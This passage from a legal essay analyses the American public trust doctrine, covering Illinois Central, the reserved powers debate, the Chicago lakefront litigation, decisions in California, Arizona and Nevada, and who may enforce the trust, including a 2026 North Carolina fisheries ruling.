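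His point about the terms is harder to answer, because judges have to supply them. The comparison with a trustee explains why legislators owe the public a duty of loyalty, but not why a transfer that breaks that duty should fail.

### Can one legislature bind the next?

Field also argued that one legislature cannot bargain away its successors' power to govern. American lawyers call this the reserved powers doctrine. It limits the protection that the Constitution's Contract Clause gives to completed grants under *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810).

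*Fletcher* arose from a sale in 1795, when the Georgia legislature sold about 35 million acres, in what is now Alabama and Mississippi, to companies that had bribed many of its members. The voters threw those members out, and the next legislature repealed the sale. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the repeal could not take the land from later buyers. He agreed that one legislature "cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature", so a new legislature can repeal the law that allowed a sale, but he held that the repeal does not undo a sale already completed under that law.

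In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court held that no legislature can sell the state's authority to protect public health and morals. The Mississippi legislature had chartered a lottery company in 1867, and the next year the state adopted a constitution that banned lotteries. The company argued that its charter was a contract the state could not break. The Court upheld the ban, writing that "the power of governing is a trust committed by the people to the government" and that no part of it can be granted away. Anyone who accepted such a charter took the risk that the state would later revoke it.

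So a state could sell land permanently but not its power to govern. The lakebed at Chicago was land, as in the Georgia case, but its owner would control a great port. Field treated it as a matter of government and relied on *Newton v. Commissioners*, in which the Court had let Ohio's legislature move a county seat that an earlier legislature had fixed in another town. The Court had reasoned that each legislature must have the same power as the one before it.

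*Stone* had already departed from *Fletcher* twelve years before *Illinois Central*, since the lottery company lost. King nevertheless calls *Illinois Central* the first crack in the precedent of *Fletcher* and counts *Stone* among the cases that repeated the older rule. In *Illinois Central*, Field applied to a grant of land the principle that a legislature cannot give away its power to govern. This works only if owning the harbour amounted to governing it, which Shiras denied. The principle would not have prevented a bad sale of a thousand acres of prairie, however valuable the land was.

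The law professor Douglas Grant makes the fullest case that reserved powers are the real basis of the decision in *Underpinnings of the Public Trust Doctrine* (2001). As Chase summarises his argument, legislative power belongs to the legislature as a lasting institution, and the members sitting in any given year hold it only temporarily. They resemble an agent whose authority ends on a known date, and who exceeds that authority by signing a contract that binds the principal for ever.

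On Grant's account, the injured party is the later legislature, which has lost a choice that should have been its own. The natural remedy is to let it take the land back, as the legislature did in 1873. A legislature can choose not to use this power, though it cannot give the power away. The argument therefore gives no reason to treat the original grant as void, or to let a court cancel a grant that today's legislators want to keep.

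The rule also limits what the legislature making the grant can get in return. A company that builds an outer harbour needs decades to recover its money, and it will pay less, or refuse to build, if the state can take the harbour back after the next election. In a 1996 case about federal contracts, Justice Antonin Scalia suggested one way to reduce this problem. He wrote that the reserved powers principle has no force against someone who only wants damages for a broken promise. A state could then always resume control but would have to compensate the company. But if it had to pay the full value of the land, the doctrine would add almost nothing to the state's ordinary power to condemn property.

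The reserved powers doctrine is a poor model for the limits on a private board's power. Boards bind their successors when they sign thirty-year leases, and courts enforce those leases. Anyone who thinks a board cannot sign away a mission needs to explain how a mission differs from a lease.

The English philosopher John Locke gave a deeper reason in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued in section 141 that legislators have only the power the people delegated to them. The people authorised them to make laws, not to choose other lawmakers, so they cannot pass that power on to anyone else. In section 149 he added that legislators hold their power as a trust for certain ends, and that the people may remove or replace them if they betray it. The passage in *Stone* about the power of governing is close to a paraphrase of Locke.

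Locke's argument implies that a legislature has no power to give the trust away, not just that the trust can be taken back later. If the people never authorised their agents to hand over an office, an attempt to do so has no effect. But Locke said that legislators could not transfer the power to make laws, and the railroad would have received docks and rents. His argument applies to the harbour only if, as Field claimed, control of a port is a kind of public power. Locke also left the remedy to the people and did not mention judges. The voters of Illinois used something like that remedy when they elected the legislature that repealed the Act. And since the people delegated the power, nothing in these two sections stops them from approving a transfer themselves.

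### A limit on every sovereign

Blumm and Schaffer (2015), in *The Federal Public Trust Doctrine*, argue more broadly that the trust is built into sovereignty and binds the federal government as well as the states. They were responding to the federal courts in Washington, which had rejected a suit by young people who said that the national government had a trust duty to protect the atmosphere. Blumm and Schaffer point out that Field cited no Illinois law as the source of the trust and compared it with the police power, which every state has simply by being a state. They think the Tenth Amendment, which reserves undelegated powers to the states or the people, preserved the limit. They also cite a 1914 Supreme Court decision that described the power to protect public health and safety as "inalienable even by express grant".

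Some state courts agree. In 2000 the Supreme Court of Hawaii described the public trust over water as part of sovereign authority, which the government "ought not, and ergo, ... cannot surrender". But a duty not to do something does not by itself remove the legal power to do it, so the "ergo" leaves out a necessary step in the argument. For example, a government ought not to pay twice the market price for a bridge, but if it does, the builder usually keeps the money.

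If Blumm and Schaffer are right, no legislature, including Congress, could lift the limit, and perhaps even the people could not do so by amending their constitution. Huffman replies that they have misread the reserved powers cases, which stop a state from contracting its authority away and so protect sovereignty rather than limit it. His reply is incomplete, because a rule that preserves the next legislature's power does limit the present one. But it does show that *Stone* and *Newton* leave each new legislature free to decide for itself and do not require legislatures to keep a particular resource forever.

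Huffman worries mainly about who would enforce such a limit. An inherent limit isn't written in a statute or constitution, so only a judge can say what it forbids, which makes the judge the "de facto sovereign". He thinks only the people and their representatives have authority to decide what is good for the public. If legislators manage a harbour badly, voters can remove them. Rasband agrees that judges are using a common-law doctrine, one that courts developed themselves, to reverse legislative decisions, which normally requires a constitutional basis. He adds that the Lake Front Act can hardly have subverted the popular will, since the legislature passed it over the governor's veto.

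Joseph Sax saw the doctrine as a "medium for democratization". A small group with a lot to gain can sometimes get its way in a legislature while the rest of the public isn't paying attention, and a court can make the legislature reconsider. Used this way, the doctrine gives voters a second chance more than it overrides them, and it is easiest to defend if the court leaves the final decision to elected officials.

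The force of Huffman's objection depends on which of the two rules a court applies. Judges who enforce a power to resume side with the current majority against an earlier one, as in *Illinois Central*, where they upheld the decision of an elected legislature. But if the legislators of 1873 had wanted to keep the grant and a court had declared it void anyway, the court would have overruled two elected legislatures in a row. Future residents have no vote, which is the usual defence of such a ruling, but they have no vote on public debt either, and courts do not usually cancel bonds for that reason.

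Even Huffman accepts that the majority was right to stop Illinois from giving away Chicago's entire harbour. He thinks the problem was monopoly, and that judges could reasonably doubt whether public officials would enforce the public's rights against such a powerful company. But he rejects turning that extreme case into a general licence for judges to supervise legislators.

### Federal law or state law?

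A clause in the Constitution would give judges firmer authority than an unwritten limit on sovereignty. In 1987 Richard Epstein proposed the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantees of due process and equal protection as the basis for the doctrine. He sees the public trust as the mirror image of eminent domain, the government's power to take private property. Just as the government must pay when it takes private land for a road, a private company should have to pay when it receives public land. If a legislature sells a harbour for less than it is worth, a few citizens gain at the expense of everyone else.

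On Epstein's theory, the problem with the grant was its low price, so a legislature could make such a sale valid by charging enough. Huffman points out that neither Field nor Shiras hinted that a higher price would have saved the grant. A higher price would not have resolved Field's complaint about control, because a railroad that had paid in full could still have left the harbour undeveloped. Judges would also have struggled to work out the right price. King quotes a Chicago legal newspaper of 1892 that put the value of the land at anywhere from six million to a hundred million dollars.

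Charles Wilkinson, another law professor, looked to Congress's power over interstate commerce, since navigable rivers and lakes were the country's early highways. Chase objects that this power concerns the relationship between Congress and the states, while Field was writing about what a state owes its own public. She proposes federal common law instead, meaning rules that federal judges develop without a statute. It would bind every state, and a state legislature could not renounce it.

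Since *Illinois Central*, the Supreme Court has described the doctrine as state law. In *Appleby v. City of New York* (1926), the city had sold two underwater lots in the Hudson River and later dredged them to improve the harbour. The Court held that the city had sold the public's right in the lots along with the private title, and would have to condemn the lots to get that right back. The justices remarked that *Illinois Central* was "necessarily a statement of Illinois law". Justice Anthony Kennedy repeated the remark in *Idaho v. Coeur d'Alene Tribe* (1997), a dispute over a lakebed. In *PPL Montana v. Montana* (2012), where the state sought back rent from a power company for the riverbeds under its dams, he wrote that the doctrine "remains a matter of state law" and that each state decides its scope.

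Blumm and Schaffer dismiss these statements as asides, because none of the three cases required the Court to decide where the doctrine came from. They note that in *Appleby* the Court also described the general principle as "recognized the country over". Chase counted 35 state courts that had relied on *Illinois Central*, 29 of which treated it as controlling. She adds that Field ignored Illinois decisions he could have used, including one from 1884 on the state's power to grant rights in submerged land. The best argument on this side, from Blumm and Schaffer, is that if the trust had been ordinary common law, the Lake Front Act should have overridden it, because ordinary common law gives way to statutes.

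The evidence from citations is weaker than it looks, because state courts often follow well-known decisions that don't bind them, as Huffman says, and before 1938 federal judges often decided common-law questions on their own view of general principles. The parties also do not seem to have thought that the trust came from federal law. Rasband found that the federal questions in the case came from the railroad, which relied on the Contract Clause and the Fourteenth Amendment. Illinois argued that the case raised no federal question and tried to keep it in state court. Chicago's lawyers told the Supreme Court that the validity of the Act was not a constitutional question.

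Grant's reading deals with the point about statutes by treating the limit as state law about what a legislature has the power to do. A legislature cannot enlarge its own powers by passing an act that exceeds them. The Contract Clause protects only a contract that exists, so a federal court has to ask whether the state was able to make one. On this view, Field was using whatever cases he could find, state or federal, to answer a question about Illinois law.

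If that is right, the people of a state could lift the limit by amending their constitution, and the state's highest court could narrow it by changing its view of the legislature's powers. Lower federal courts have generally followed Kennedy's statement in *PPL Montana*. One state can therefore treat the sale of a harbour as void, another can treat such a sale as revocable, and a third can let it stand.

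## When may trust property be given away after all?

In *Illinois Central*, Justice Field allowed a state to give up a piece of lakebed if doing so served the public's interest in the water, or if the loss would not substantially impair what remained. The strictness of the ban on giveaways depends mostly on how judges apply these two exceptions. Chicago has a long record of such cases because much of its lakefront stands on filled lakebed, and people have been suing over it for well over a century.

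### Lake Shore Drive and the years of deference

In 1889 the Illinois legislature let Chicago's Lincoln Park commissioners extend Lake Shore Drive across the shallows of Lake Michigan. To pay for the road, the commissioners would sell the lakebed between the old shoreline and the new road to the shore's owners for $100 a foot. The project covered about 93 acres, and the attorney general sued to stop it.

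In *People v. Kirk* (1896), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the plan. The judges wrote that they would have had "no hesitation in condemning" it if policy had been theirs to decide. But they asked only whether it would interfere with navigation, commerce or fishing. The trial judge had found that a few tugs and pleasure boats used the shallows, while ships kept well out to avoid them. So the public was losing little that the trust protected, even though the shore owners could use their new land as they pleased.

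The judges added that the legislature represents both the state, which holds the title, and the public, which benefits from it. They quoted a Rhode Island ruling that a legislature, as the people's representative, can release the public's right. In an ordinary trust, this would be like Daniel signing a release on Mina's behalf. The judges were less worried than Mina would be, because voters who disliked the sale could elect better legislators. They still accepted that no statute could authorise a sale that materially interfered with shipping or fishing.

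Two years later the same court refused to let the Illinois Central fill 4.48 acres for an engine house. The railroad claimed a right under its charter to take one parcel after another for its own use, according to the Illinois Supreme Court's *People ex rel. Scott v. Chicago Park District* (1976). Justice Shiras had asked in his *Illinois Central* dissent how the validity of a grant could depend on its size. It didn't in these two cases, since the court allowed 93 acres for a public road but refused the much smaller parcel for the railroad's private use.

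For about the next 75 years, the legislature's approval was nearly always enough. *Lakefront and the Public Trust Doctrine* (2021), by Kearney and Merrill on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, covers this period. In 1909 the legislature granted 234 acres to U.S. Steel, which had already enlarged its South Works mill by dumping slag in the lake. Park authorities gave shore owners strips of lakebed about 100 feet wide in exchange for their rights of access to the water, and nobody sued. In the early 1960s Northwestern University doubled its campus by filling in part of the lake. Its lawyers knew of *Illinois Central* but called it "very old" and "obsolete".

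The change began in 1970 with *Paepcke v. Public Building Commission*. The Illinois Supreme Court allowed a school to be built in an inland park, but it quoted with approval a new article by Joseph Sax. Sax had written that courts should be sceptical when a government turns over a freely available public resource to private interests.

### The steel mill and the university

The court acted on that scepticism in *Scott*. In 1963 the legislature had voted to sell U.S. Steel another 194.6 acres for $19,460, or $100 an acre. The bill's drafters plainly had Field's exceptions in mind, because it declared that the grant was "in aid of commerce" and would create "no impairment of the public interest in the lands and waters remaining". The company did not offer the money until 1973. By then the attorney general opposed the sale. He sued, and the governor and three other state officers joined his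 side.

The Illinois Supreme Court held the act void, with three justices dissenting. The majority said that judges should consider what legislators say about a law's purpose but need not believe it. The plant would create jobs, but the majority called this benefit "too indirect, intangible and elusive", because almost anything built on filled lakebed would employ someone. It also thought the fill would harm public use of nearby waters. It concluded that the grant's main purpose was private.

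This was stricter than Field's second exception, which allowed a purely private use if it did not harm the remaining waters. The majority said the fill would harm them but spent little time on the point. Justice Underwood, dissenting, noted that the fill would not disrupt shipping into Calumet Harbor and that visitors would have had to cross the steel mill to reach the new land. He also thought the price less absurd than it looked, since walling off and filling the site would cost between $107,000 and $162,000 an acre. Under the test in *Kirk*, U.S. Steel should probably have won.

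The majority's better argument was that the public now used the lake differently. It quoted New Jersey judges who had extended the public's rights to swimming and other recreation, and noted that the Illinois constitution of 1970 gave everyone a right to a healthful environment. If people come to a shoreline mostly to swim, a court that considers only harm to shipping will miss most of the harm. But if the standard changes with public use, a grant can be lawful when legislators make it and unlawful by the time the buyer pays. Underwood worried about older grants to other steel companies. U.S. Steel had not yet received the land, so the new standard disrupted only its plans.

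Loyola University tried to meet the court's concerns in advance. Its campus on the north side of Chicago had run out of room, and in 1988 the legislature granted it about 18.5 acres of the lake. Loyola planned to build a running track and playing fields there, and to put lawns and paths along the edge. The public would have had unrestricted use of about 2.1 acres, and Loyola could not unreasonably deny access to the rest. The terms prohibited buildings and car parks, and the state could take the land back if Loyola tried to transfer it to anyone but a nonprofit educational institution.

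In *Lake Michigan Federation v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1990), Judge Marvin Aspen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois permanently barred the project. He found that the grant's main purpose was to give Loyola a larger campus. The university argued that the public would gain because the existing shoreline was private and badly eroded. Aspen replied that the public could already use all 18.5 acres as open water, so it would be giving up most of the site in exchange for a path around the edge.

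Aspen doubted that the conditions would last. A later legislature could lift them, or the state could decline to enforce them. Even if they stayed in force, Loyola would decide who came onto the land, and its rights would be superior to the public's. It made no difference to him how "reputable and highly motivated" the new owner was. A board that proposed to give its mission to another respected nonprofit would face the same problem, because conditions protect the public only as long as someone enforces them.

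Aspen went too far in one respect. The last of the three principles he drew from earlier cases was that courts should strike down "any attempt by the state to relinquish its power over a public resource". Taken literally, this would abolish both of Field's exceptions and make *Kirk* wrong, although Aspen cited Field's opinion and *Kirk* in support. No higher court ruled on the point, because Loyola abandoned the project. Kearney and Merrill report in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lakefront and the Public Trust Doctrine Today* that Loyola had spent the money on consultants and lawyers. They contrast Loyola with Northwestern, about four miles up the shore, which had filled more of the lake with less public access and no comparable environmental review.

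### Ownership or control

Field asked who would control the harbour, but lawyers in the later Chicago cases have argued a great deal about who holds the title.

Soldier Field, the home of the Chicago Bears football team, stands on filled lakebed that belongs to the Chicago Park District. In 2000 the Bears and their league offered $200 million towards rebuilding it, and the legislature authorised $399 million in public bonds. The public was to get a modern stadium and better parking. The Bears could use the stadium on game days and for six club events a year, and could ask for up to 34 other events. Nobody, including the Park District, could use the pitch in the five days before a game. The agreement ran to 2033, and the team could extend it by up to twenty years.

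In *Friends of the Parks v. Chicago Park District* (2003), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the deal, reasoning that the Park District "is, and will remain, the owner" and had not abdicated control. The court also deferred to the legislature much more than the majority had in 1976. Lawmakers had again promised jobs, but this time the court said the project served the public whether or not the jobs appeared, because people would still attend games and concerts there. One justice noted in a separate opinion that those people would have to buy tickets, so they had no right to enter.

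A harder case soon arose in the same park. The filmmaker George Lucas wanted to build a museum of narrative art south of the stadium, on land that the city had reclaimed from the lake, mostly in the 1920s, and that was now a car park. According to *Lakefront Preserved, Lucas Museum Looks Elsewhere*, an account by Friends of the Parks, which fought the plan, officials had long ago designated the area as parkland. City leaders expected the museum to bring tourists and jobs. In 2015 the legislature allowed park districts to lease land to museums for up to 99 years at a time, provided that the public could use the grounds and the building eventually passed to the district. The Park District then leased the site to Lucas's foundation for $10. The lease was for 99 years and could be renewed twice for the same length, so it could have lasted until 2312.

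Chicago's lawyers asked a federal judge to dismiss the challenge. They argued that the doctrine applied only when a government gave up its title completely, and under the lease the Park District would hold the title forever. Judge John Darrah of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused in *Friends of the Parks v. Chicago Park District* (2016). He observed that the Supreme Court in *Illinois Central* "spoke in broader terms of control". The museum would own its building for the whole lease and have exclusive control of it, which the Bears never had at Soldier Field.

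Darrah held only that the challengers had alleged enough for the case to go on. He did not decide whether the lease was lawful, and he left the museum's public benefits for a later stage. The case never reached that stage because Lucas gave up waiting and took the museum to Los Angeles.

The Bears and Lucas cases are easier to reconcile by looking at control rather than title. The Park District held title in both, but the Bears were one user among several, under an agreement that would expire within a few decades, while Lucas's foundation would have run its site alone for up to three centuries. Judges may prefer to ask about title because a deed usually answers the question, whereas every tenant has some control and judges would have to decide how much is too much. But a rule about title is easy to avoid, because a competent lawyer can turn almost any sale into a very long lease.

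A nonprofit board could do the same thing by keeping every share in its company while signing a contract that let an investor choose the company's products, safety rules and directors. The board would then no longer be in charge of the mission.

The Obama Presidential Center raised the same question. According to a critical account published by the Hoover Institution, the Park District passed land in Jackson Park to the city for $1, and the city planned to let the centre use it without formally transferring title. The centre would include a museum, a public library branch, athletic facilities and a playground. A group called Protect Our Parks sued in 2018.

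Judge John Robert Blakey ruled for the city in 2019. As Kearney and Merrill explain in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lakefront and the Confoundments of the Public Trust Doctrine*, he thought the strictness of review should depend on the land. Filling open water needs the most justification, and a new use for land filled long ago needs less. The site in Jackson Park had never been under the lake, so he thought the legislature's express permission was enough. This makes sense if the doctrine exists to protect water. It also means the result in the Lucas case might have been different if the museum had chosen a site a short distance inland.

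A federal appeals court set aside Blakey's ruling in 2020 because the challengers had not shown the kind of personal injury that federal courts require. They sued again, and in 2024 the appeals court rejected their claims under Illinois law. They then asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case, with Richard Epstein as one of the lawyers on their *Reply Brief* (2024), but the Court declined in 2025.

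In the newest Chicago dispute, the Army Corps of Engineers wants to build a new disposal facility on top of a 45-acre lakebed site in southeast Chicago where it stores sediment dredged from the harbour. The Environmental Law & Policy Center's *CDF Complaint* (2023) alleges that this would violate both an Illinois statute and the public trust. Chicago-Kent College of Law's *The History of Calumet Park* (2025) describes the challengers' argument that the old facility should have closed after ten years, and that Chicago has no authority to allow an expansion on lakebed that Illinois holds in trust. Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul filed a brief in the case. The dispute is about whether one public body can let another keep using trust land long after the agreed time, even though no private buyer is involved.

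Kearney and Merrill compare this line of cases to a roulette wheel. Loyola and Lucas both abandoned their projects before any appeal court had ruled, so a single trial judge could in practice decide whether a plan approved by legislators went ahead. The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because the outcomes follow a pattern. The projects that failed would have given a private body lasting control of lakebed or former lakebed, while the Park District kept real control of Soldier Field, and the Obama site was never lakebed. But the pattern would have been much harder for Loyola's lawyers to see in 1988 than it is now, with Northwestern's new campus just up the shore.

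### California and grants that are never final

California courts are less inclined to cancel a sale. They usually let the buyer keep the land subject to the public's rights, much as a farmer can own land that a public road crosses.

In *City of Berkeley v. Superior Court* (1980), private companies owned lots along San Francisco Bay that state commissioners had sold under an 1870 statute. The Supreme Court of California disagreed with earlier decisions that had treated such lots as free of the trust, because the statute did not clearly say that the state was giving up the public's rights. The public kept its rights in lots that were still fit for trust uses, such as those the tide still covered. Lots that earlier owners had filled, and that were no longer useful for those purposes, belonged to their owners outright. The companies received no compensation, since they kept their titles.

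This compromise protects people who had already spent money on their land, but it has the awkward result that an owner who filled a marsh in 1900 ended up better off than a neighbour who left theirs alone.

Three years later the same court applied the doctrine to water itself. In 1940 state officials had given Los Angeles permits to take almost the entire flow of four of the five streams that feed Mono Lake. The officials knew this would damage the lake but believed they had no power to refuse. By the early 1980s the lake had lost about a third of its surface area. An island had become a peninsula, so coyotes could reach the gulls that nested there.

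In *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), the court held that Los Angeles had no permanent right to take water in a way that harmed the trust, but it did not order the city to stop. It accepted that California could not have grown without moving water long distances, and that the state may sometimes allow harm to a lake because people need the water elsewhere. Officials must still consider the harm before they allocate water, and avoid it where feasible. They must also keep supervising the allocations they have made, and may reconsider even an old one if it looks wrong in light of new knowledge or needs. In 1994, California's water board cut the city's diversions so that Mono Lake could rise.

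The Mono Lake rule is in some ways weaker than the Illinois rule, because officials can allow serious harm if they have properly considered it. It is stronger in that a water user in California can never be certain the state won't reconsider, whereas a Chicago landowner whose title survives a lawsuit can usually stop worrying. Field had reasoned that a harbour may need different laws on different days. The Mono Lake decision turns that point into a continuing duty for officials to check whether earlier decisions still make sense. A board with a long-term mission could similarly keep the power to reopen any major contract, although its partners would charge for the uncertainty.

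Nevada's judges have retreated from this consequence, though Ryan describes their approach as mixed. In a 2020 decision about Walker Lake, which has also shrunk because farmers upstream take its water, the Supreme Court of Nevada agreed that the trust covers all the state's waters, including those people already hold rights to. But it held that the doctrine does not permit a court to reallocate rights that earlier proceedings had finally settled, so the trust can do little to help a shrinking lake. Farmers and towns had relied on those rights for generations, and the majority thought the state's water statutes already took account of the public interest.

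### Arizona, Nevada and the price of a riverbed

For most of the twentieth century, people treated Arizona's dry and half-dry riverbeds as private land. In the 1980s state officials began to claim some of them, because Arizona would have acquired the bed of any river that was navigable when it became a state in 1912. Landowners and gravel companies objected, and in 1987 the legislature gave up most of the state's claims. It offered landowners along the Gila, Salt and Verde rivers a deed for $25 an acre.

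In *Arizona Center for Law in the Public Interest v. Hassell* (1991), an Arizona appeals court struck down the legislature's giveaway of the state's riverbed claims. Nobody had worked out which claims were valid or what the land was worth to the public, so the legislature could not have known what it was giving away. The judges required officials to examine particular land before parting with it, and they thought a court should check both the purpose and the price. They did not say the state must keep every riverbed.

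The Supreme Court of Nevada turned these ideas into a test in *Lawrence v. Clark County* (2011). The legislature had ordered the state's land registrar to transfer land beside the Colorado River to Clark County. The registrar refused to transfer about 330 acres that might once have been under the river. The court held that, if the land was trust property, the state could transfer it only for a public purpose, in return for fair consideration, and consistently with its duty to maintain the trust for present and future generations. The court sent the case back for a judge to find out whether the river had covered the land and how it had dried out.

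The buyer in *Lawrence* was a county, so the case also shows that a transfer between public bodies may need justifying. The fair price condition is new as well, since price played no part in Field's test. In Nevada, a transfer that harms future generations is unlawful at any price, and an otherwise lawful transfer can fail because the price is too low. The sale to U.S. Steel at $100 an acre might well have failed there on price alone.

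The three conditions are clearer than anything the Illinois courts have produced, and they would have given Loyola something definite to plan for. The last is the hardest to apply because it requires a judge to say what future generations need from a piece of land, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about what the test requires.

### Who can change the rule?

Kearney and Merrill trace much of the doctrine's uncertainty to Field's opinion, which left open whether the ban is absolute or only a default that legislators can change. State courts have given different answers.

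Idaho largely leaves the question to legislators. In 1996, after several state court decisions had suggested that the trust might limit private water rights, the Idaho legislature passed a statute that confined the doctrine to the beds of navigable waters. The doctrine can still restrict the sale of a lakebed, but it has no effect on who may take water from a stream. Ryan calls this an outright rejection of the trust as a limit on water rights. A challenge like the one over Mono Lake would fail under such a law.

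Arizona's legislature tried something similar at about the same time, telling the courts to ignore the public trust when they decided competing claims to the state's rivers. The Supreme Court of Arizona struck down this provision in *San Carlos Apache Tribe v. Superior Court* (1999). It reasoned that the doctrine is a constitutional limit on the legislature's power to give away what the state holds in trust, so legislators cannot order judges to disregard it. The court left judges to decide whether, and how far, the trust affects water rights.

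Nevada seems closer to Arizona. The court in *Lawrence* said that the doctrine is "not simply a common law remnant". *The Federal Public Trust Doctrine of Illinois Central* (Smith, 2021) quotes this phrase as evidence that the trust comes with sovereignty. The Nevada court also relied on a clause in the state constitution that restricts gifts of public property to private companies.

Even where legislators cannot abolish the trust, they can sometimes release a particular piece of land from it. California courts allow this when the legislature finds that a parcel is no longer useful for trust purposes. An express finding is valuable because it forces legislators to admit in public what they are doing. It is much less reliable as proof that the public will benefit, as the bill for U.S. Steel showed. The legislators who granted lakebed to Loyola had also stated that they held it in trust and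 that the grant was consistent with that trust. Aspen was not persuaded, and wrote that "the doctrine would have no teeth" if judges simply accepted such statements.

Kearney and Merrill nevertheless recommend requiring explicit approval by the state legislature, because it is a broadly representative body. Michael Blumm, in *The Public Trust Doctrine and the Chicago Lakefront*, finds it surprising that they want Illinois courts to put the doctrine clearly under legislative control. He has a point, because the Lake Front Act was itself an explicit approval by the legislature. Their rule would have stopped a city council or a park board from giving the harbour away on its own, but it would not have stopped the legislature. On the other hand, legislators face voters, unlike Judges Aspen and Darrah.

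The people of a state can also write their own terms into its constitution. Florida's constitution declares that the state holds the beds of its navigable waters in trust for all the people, and it allows sales only when they are authorised by law and in the public interest. Judges could disagree about much of that wording, but voters could change it. Voters in Arizona and Nevada could presumably do the same, to the extent that the trust there depends on clauses in their state constitutions.

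But the judges in *Hassell* described the state's responsibility for its riverbeds as part of statehood itself, and Blumm and Schaffer make a similar claim about every American government. On that view, an amendment allowing the outright sale of Chicago's harbour would fail even if every voter in Illinois supported it. A court that struck down the amendment would have to justify its ruling as protecting people who were too young to vote or not yet born, since the voters had agreed to the sale.

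## Who can enforce the trust?

If Daniel misuses the money he holds for Mina, Mina can sue him. In a public trust the state is the trustee, and the attorney general, who normally goes to court for the public, is the state's own lawyer. This arrangement works when new officials want to undo what their predecessors did. Illinois sued the Illinois Central Railroad in 1883, after the legislature had turned against the grant, and in the 1970s the state's attorney general opposed a sale to U.S. Steel that an earlier legislature had approved. But if current officials support a giveaway, none of them is likely to sue.

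A citizen who sues instead may lose before any judge considers the giveaway itself. Courts usually require standing, which means the person suing must have been harmed personally, and someone who shares a harbour with millions of others may not have been. States also have sovereign immunity, so a citizen can sue a state only with its consent or under a recognised exception. Some laws create a public right but let only officials enforce it.

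### Sax's answer

Sax (1970), in *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law*, argued that courts should let citizens sue. While he was writing, citizens brought several dozen suits against the agencies that were supposed to protect the public, over matters such as offshore oil, highways and airport extensions. He thought the public trust doctrine could help them only if it gave the general public a legal right that citizens could enforce against the government.

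Sax wanted judges to notice when a small agency, working closely with the people who stood to gain, had made a decision that the wider public had hardly heard about, and to block the project until the legislature had openly approved it. He did not want them to decide what every park or wetland was for. His model was a 1966 Massachusetts case about Mount Greylock, the state's highest mountain. A public authority had leased part of the mountain's reservation for a commercial ski resort. Local citizens sued, and the court cancelled the lease because the legislature had never clearly authorised such a business on public land. The promoters could still ask the legislature for permission, but they would have had to do so in public.

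Sax's remedy is less useful when the legislature knowingly gives away trust property, as Illinois did in 1869 when it overrode the governor's veto. Sending the question back to the same legislators would probably have produced the same answer. The remedy works better against a careless or captured agency than against a determined legislative majority.

Michigan soon passed a citizen-suit law, which Sax had drafted, that let any member of the public sue over environmental harm. The magazine Resources reported that people filed at least two suits on 1 October 1970, the day the law took effect, and that legislators in at least five other states had introduced similar bills.

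### Who may sue, and whom

In the same year, the Illinois Supreme Court allowed citizens to sue under the doctrine without a statute authorising them to do so. In *Droste v. Kerner* (1966), it had turned away a taxpayer who challenged the sale of lakebed to U.S. Steel, because he had suffered no special injury. The court held the same sale void ten years later, when the attorney general brought the case. In *Paepcke v. Public Building Commission* (1970), Chicago residents objected to plans for school buildings in two public parks. The court let them sue as taxpayers and beneficiaries of the trust, reasoning that the doctrine would mean very little if the public had to wait for the government to act. The residents lost on the merits because the court found that the legislature had authorised the change of use.

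Federal judges apply their own rules on standing and are not bound by *Paepcke*. An Illinois court might well have heard the public trust claim against the Obama Presidential Center that a federal court declined to hear in 2020.

California also lets members of the public enforce the trust, but they usually have to sue the responsible agency. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. FPL Group* (2008), an environmental group sued the owners of wind turbines at Altamont Pass, east of San Francisco, because the blades were killing eagles, hawks and owls. The California Court of Appeal agreed that the trust covers wild birds and that citizens can sue to protect them. But it rejected the suit because the group should have sued the counties that issued the turbines' permits.

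The court drew on ordinary trust law. If a builder damages a house that Daniel holds for Mina, Daniel should sue the builder, and if he does nothing, Mina's claim is normally against Daniel. The judges also worried that if any citizen could sue any turbine owner, courts would be deciding where turbines should stand and when they should run, without the counties' staff or records. Requiring citizens to sue the agency rather than the turbine owner makes sense if a court can make the agency do its job, but it leaves them with nobody to sue where the agency is immune.

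### North Carolina's fish

In August 2026, in a suit begun in 2020, a North Carolina judge held the state liable for failing to look after its coastal fisheries. According to the Coastal Conservation Association's *Court rules North Carolina violated legal duty to protect coastal fisheries*, the plaintiffs were the association's North Carolina branch, which represents recreational anglers, and 86 citizens, including five former members of the state's Marine Fisheries Commission.

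The state first argued that sovereign immunity barred the case. Its Court of Appeals rejected that argument in 2022, Carolina Journal's *Unanimous N.C. Appeals Court rules state can be sued* reports. The judges repeated a line from a 1903 decision, close to Field's reasoning, that the state can no more abdicate this duty than its police powers. They also found duties to protect fisheries in two clauses of the state constitution, one of which declares a right to hunt and fish that "shall be forever preserved for the public good".

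After a trial of about six weeks, Judge Bryan Collins found in the Wake County Superior Court's *Order in Liability Phase* (2026) that the commercial catch of finfish had risen from 40 million pounds in 1972 to more than 90 million in 1981. It is now half its early-1970s level. In 1997 the legislature had told officials to manage for "long-term viability", which the experts at trial took to mean enough breeding fish, including older ones, for a stock to sustain itself. None of the 13 state-managed stocks met that standard. The state has banned catching river herring for nearly 15 years because the stock collapsed, and the commercial bay scallop catch has fallen to less than a tenth of 1 per cent of its historic level.

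The two sides disagreed about how good a trustee the state had to be. During the trial, the state's lawyers proposed a test of whether the public had a meaningful opportunity to fish. Three months afterwards, they proposed a test of whether officials had acted "in good faith" and "with ordinary prudence". They took this test from two cases, from 1875 and 1881, about trustees who had put other people's money into Confederate bonds or currency. Collins refused to use it because the state had spent years arguing that private trust law had nothing to do with the public trust, and he thought the Civil War had made the old cases unusually lenient. He added that modern trust law, which demands care, skill and caution, would not have helped the state either.

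Collins also rejected the argument that the state owed nothing to future generations. When the state pointed to gaps in the data, he replied that collecting the data was part of its job, so the gaps were evidence of mismanagement. That reasoning matters for enforcement because a trustee usually controls the records an outsider needs to prove a breach.

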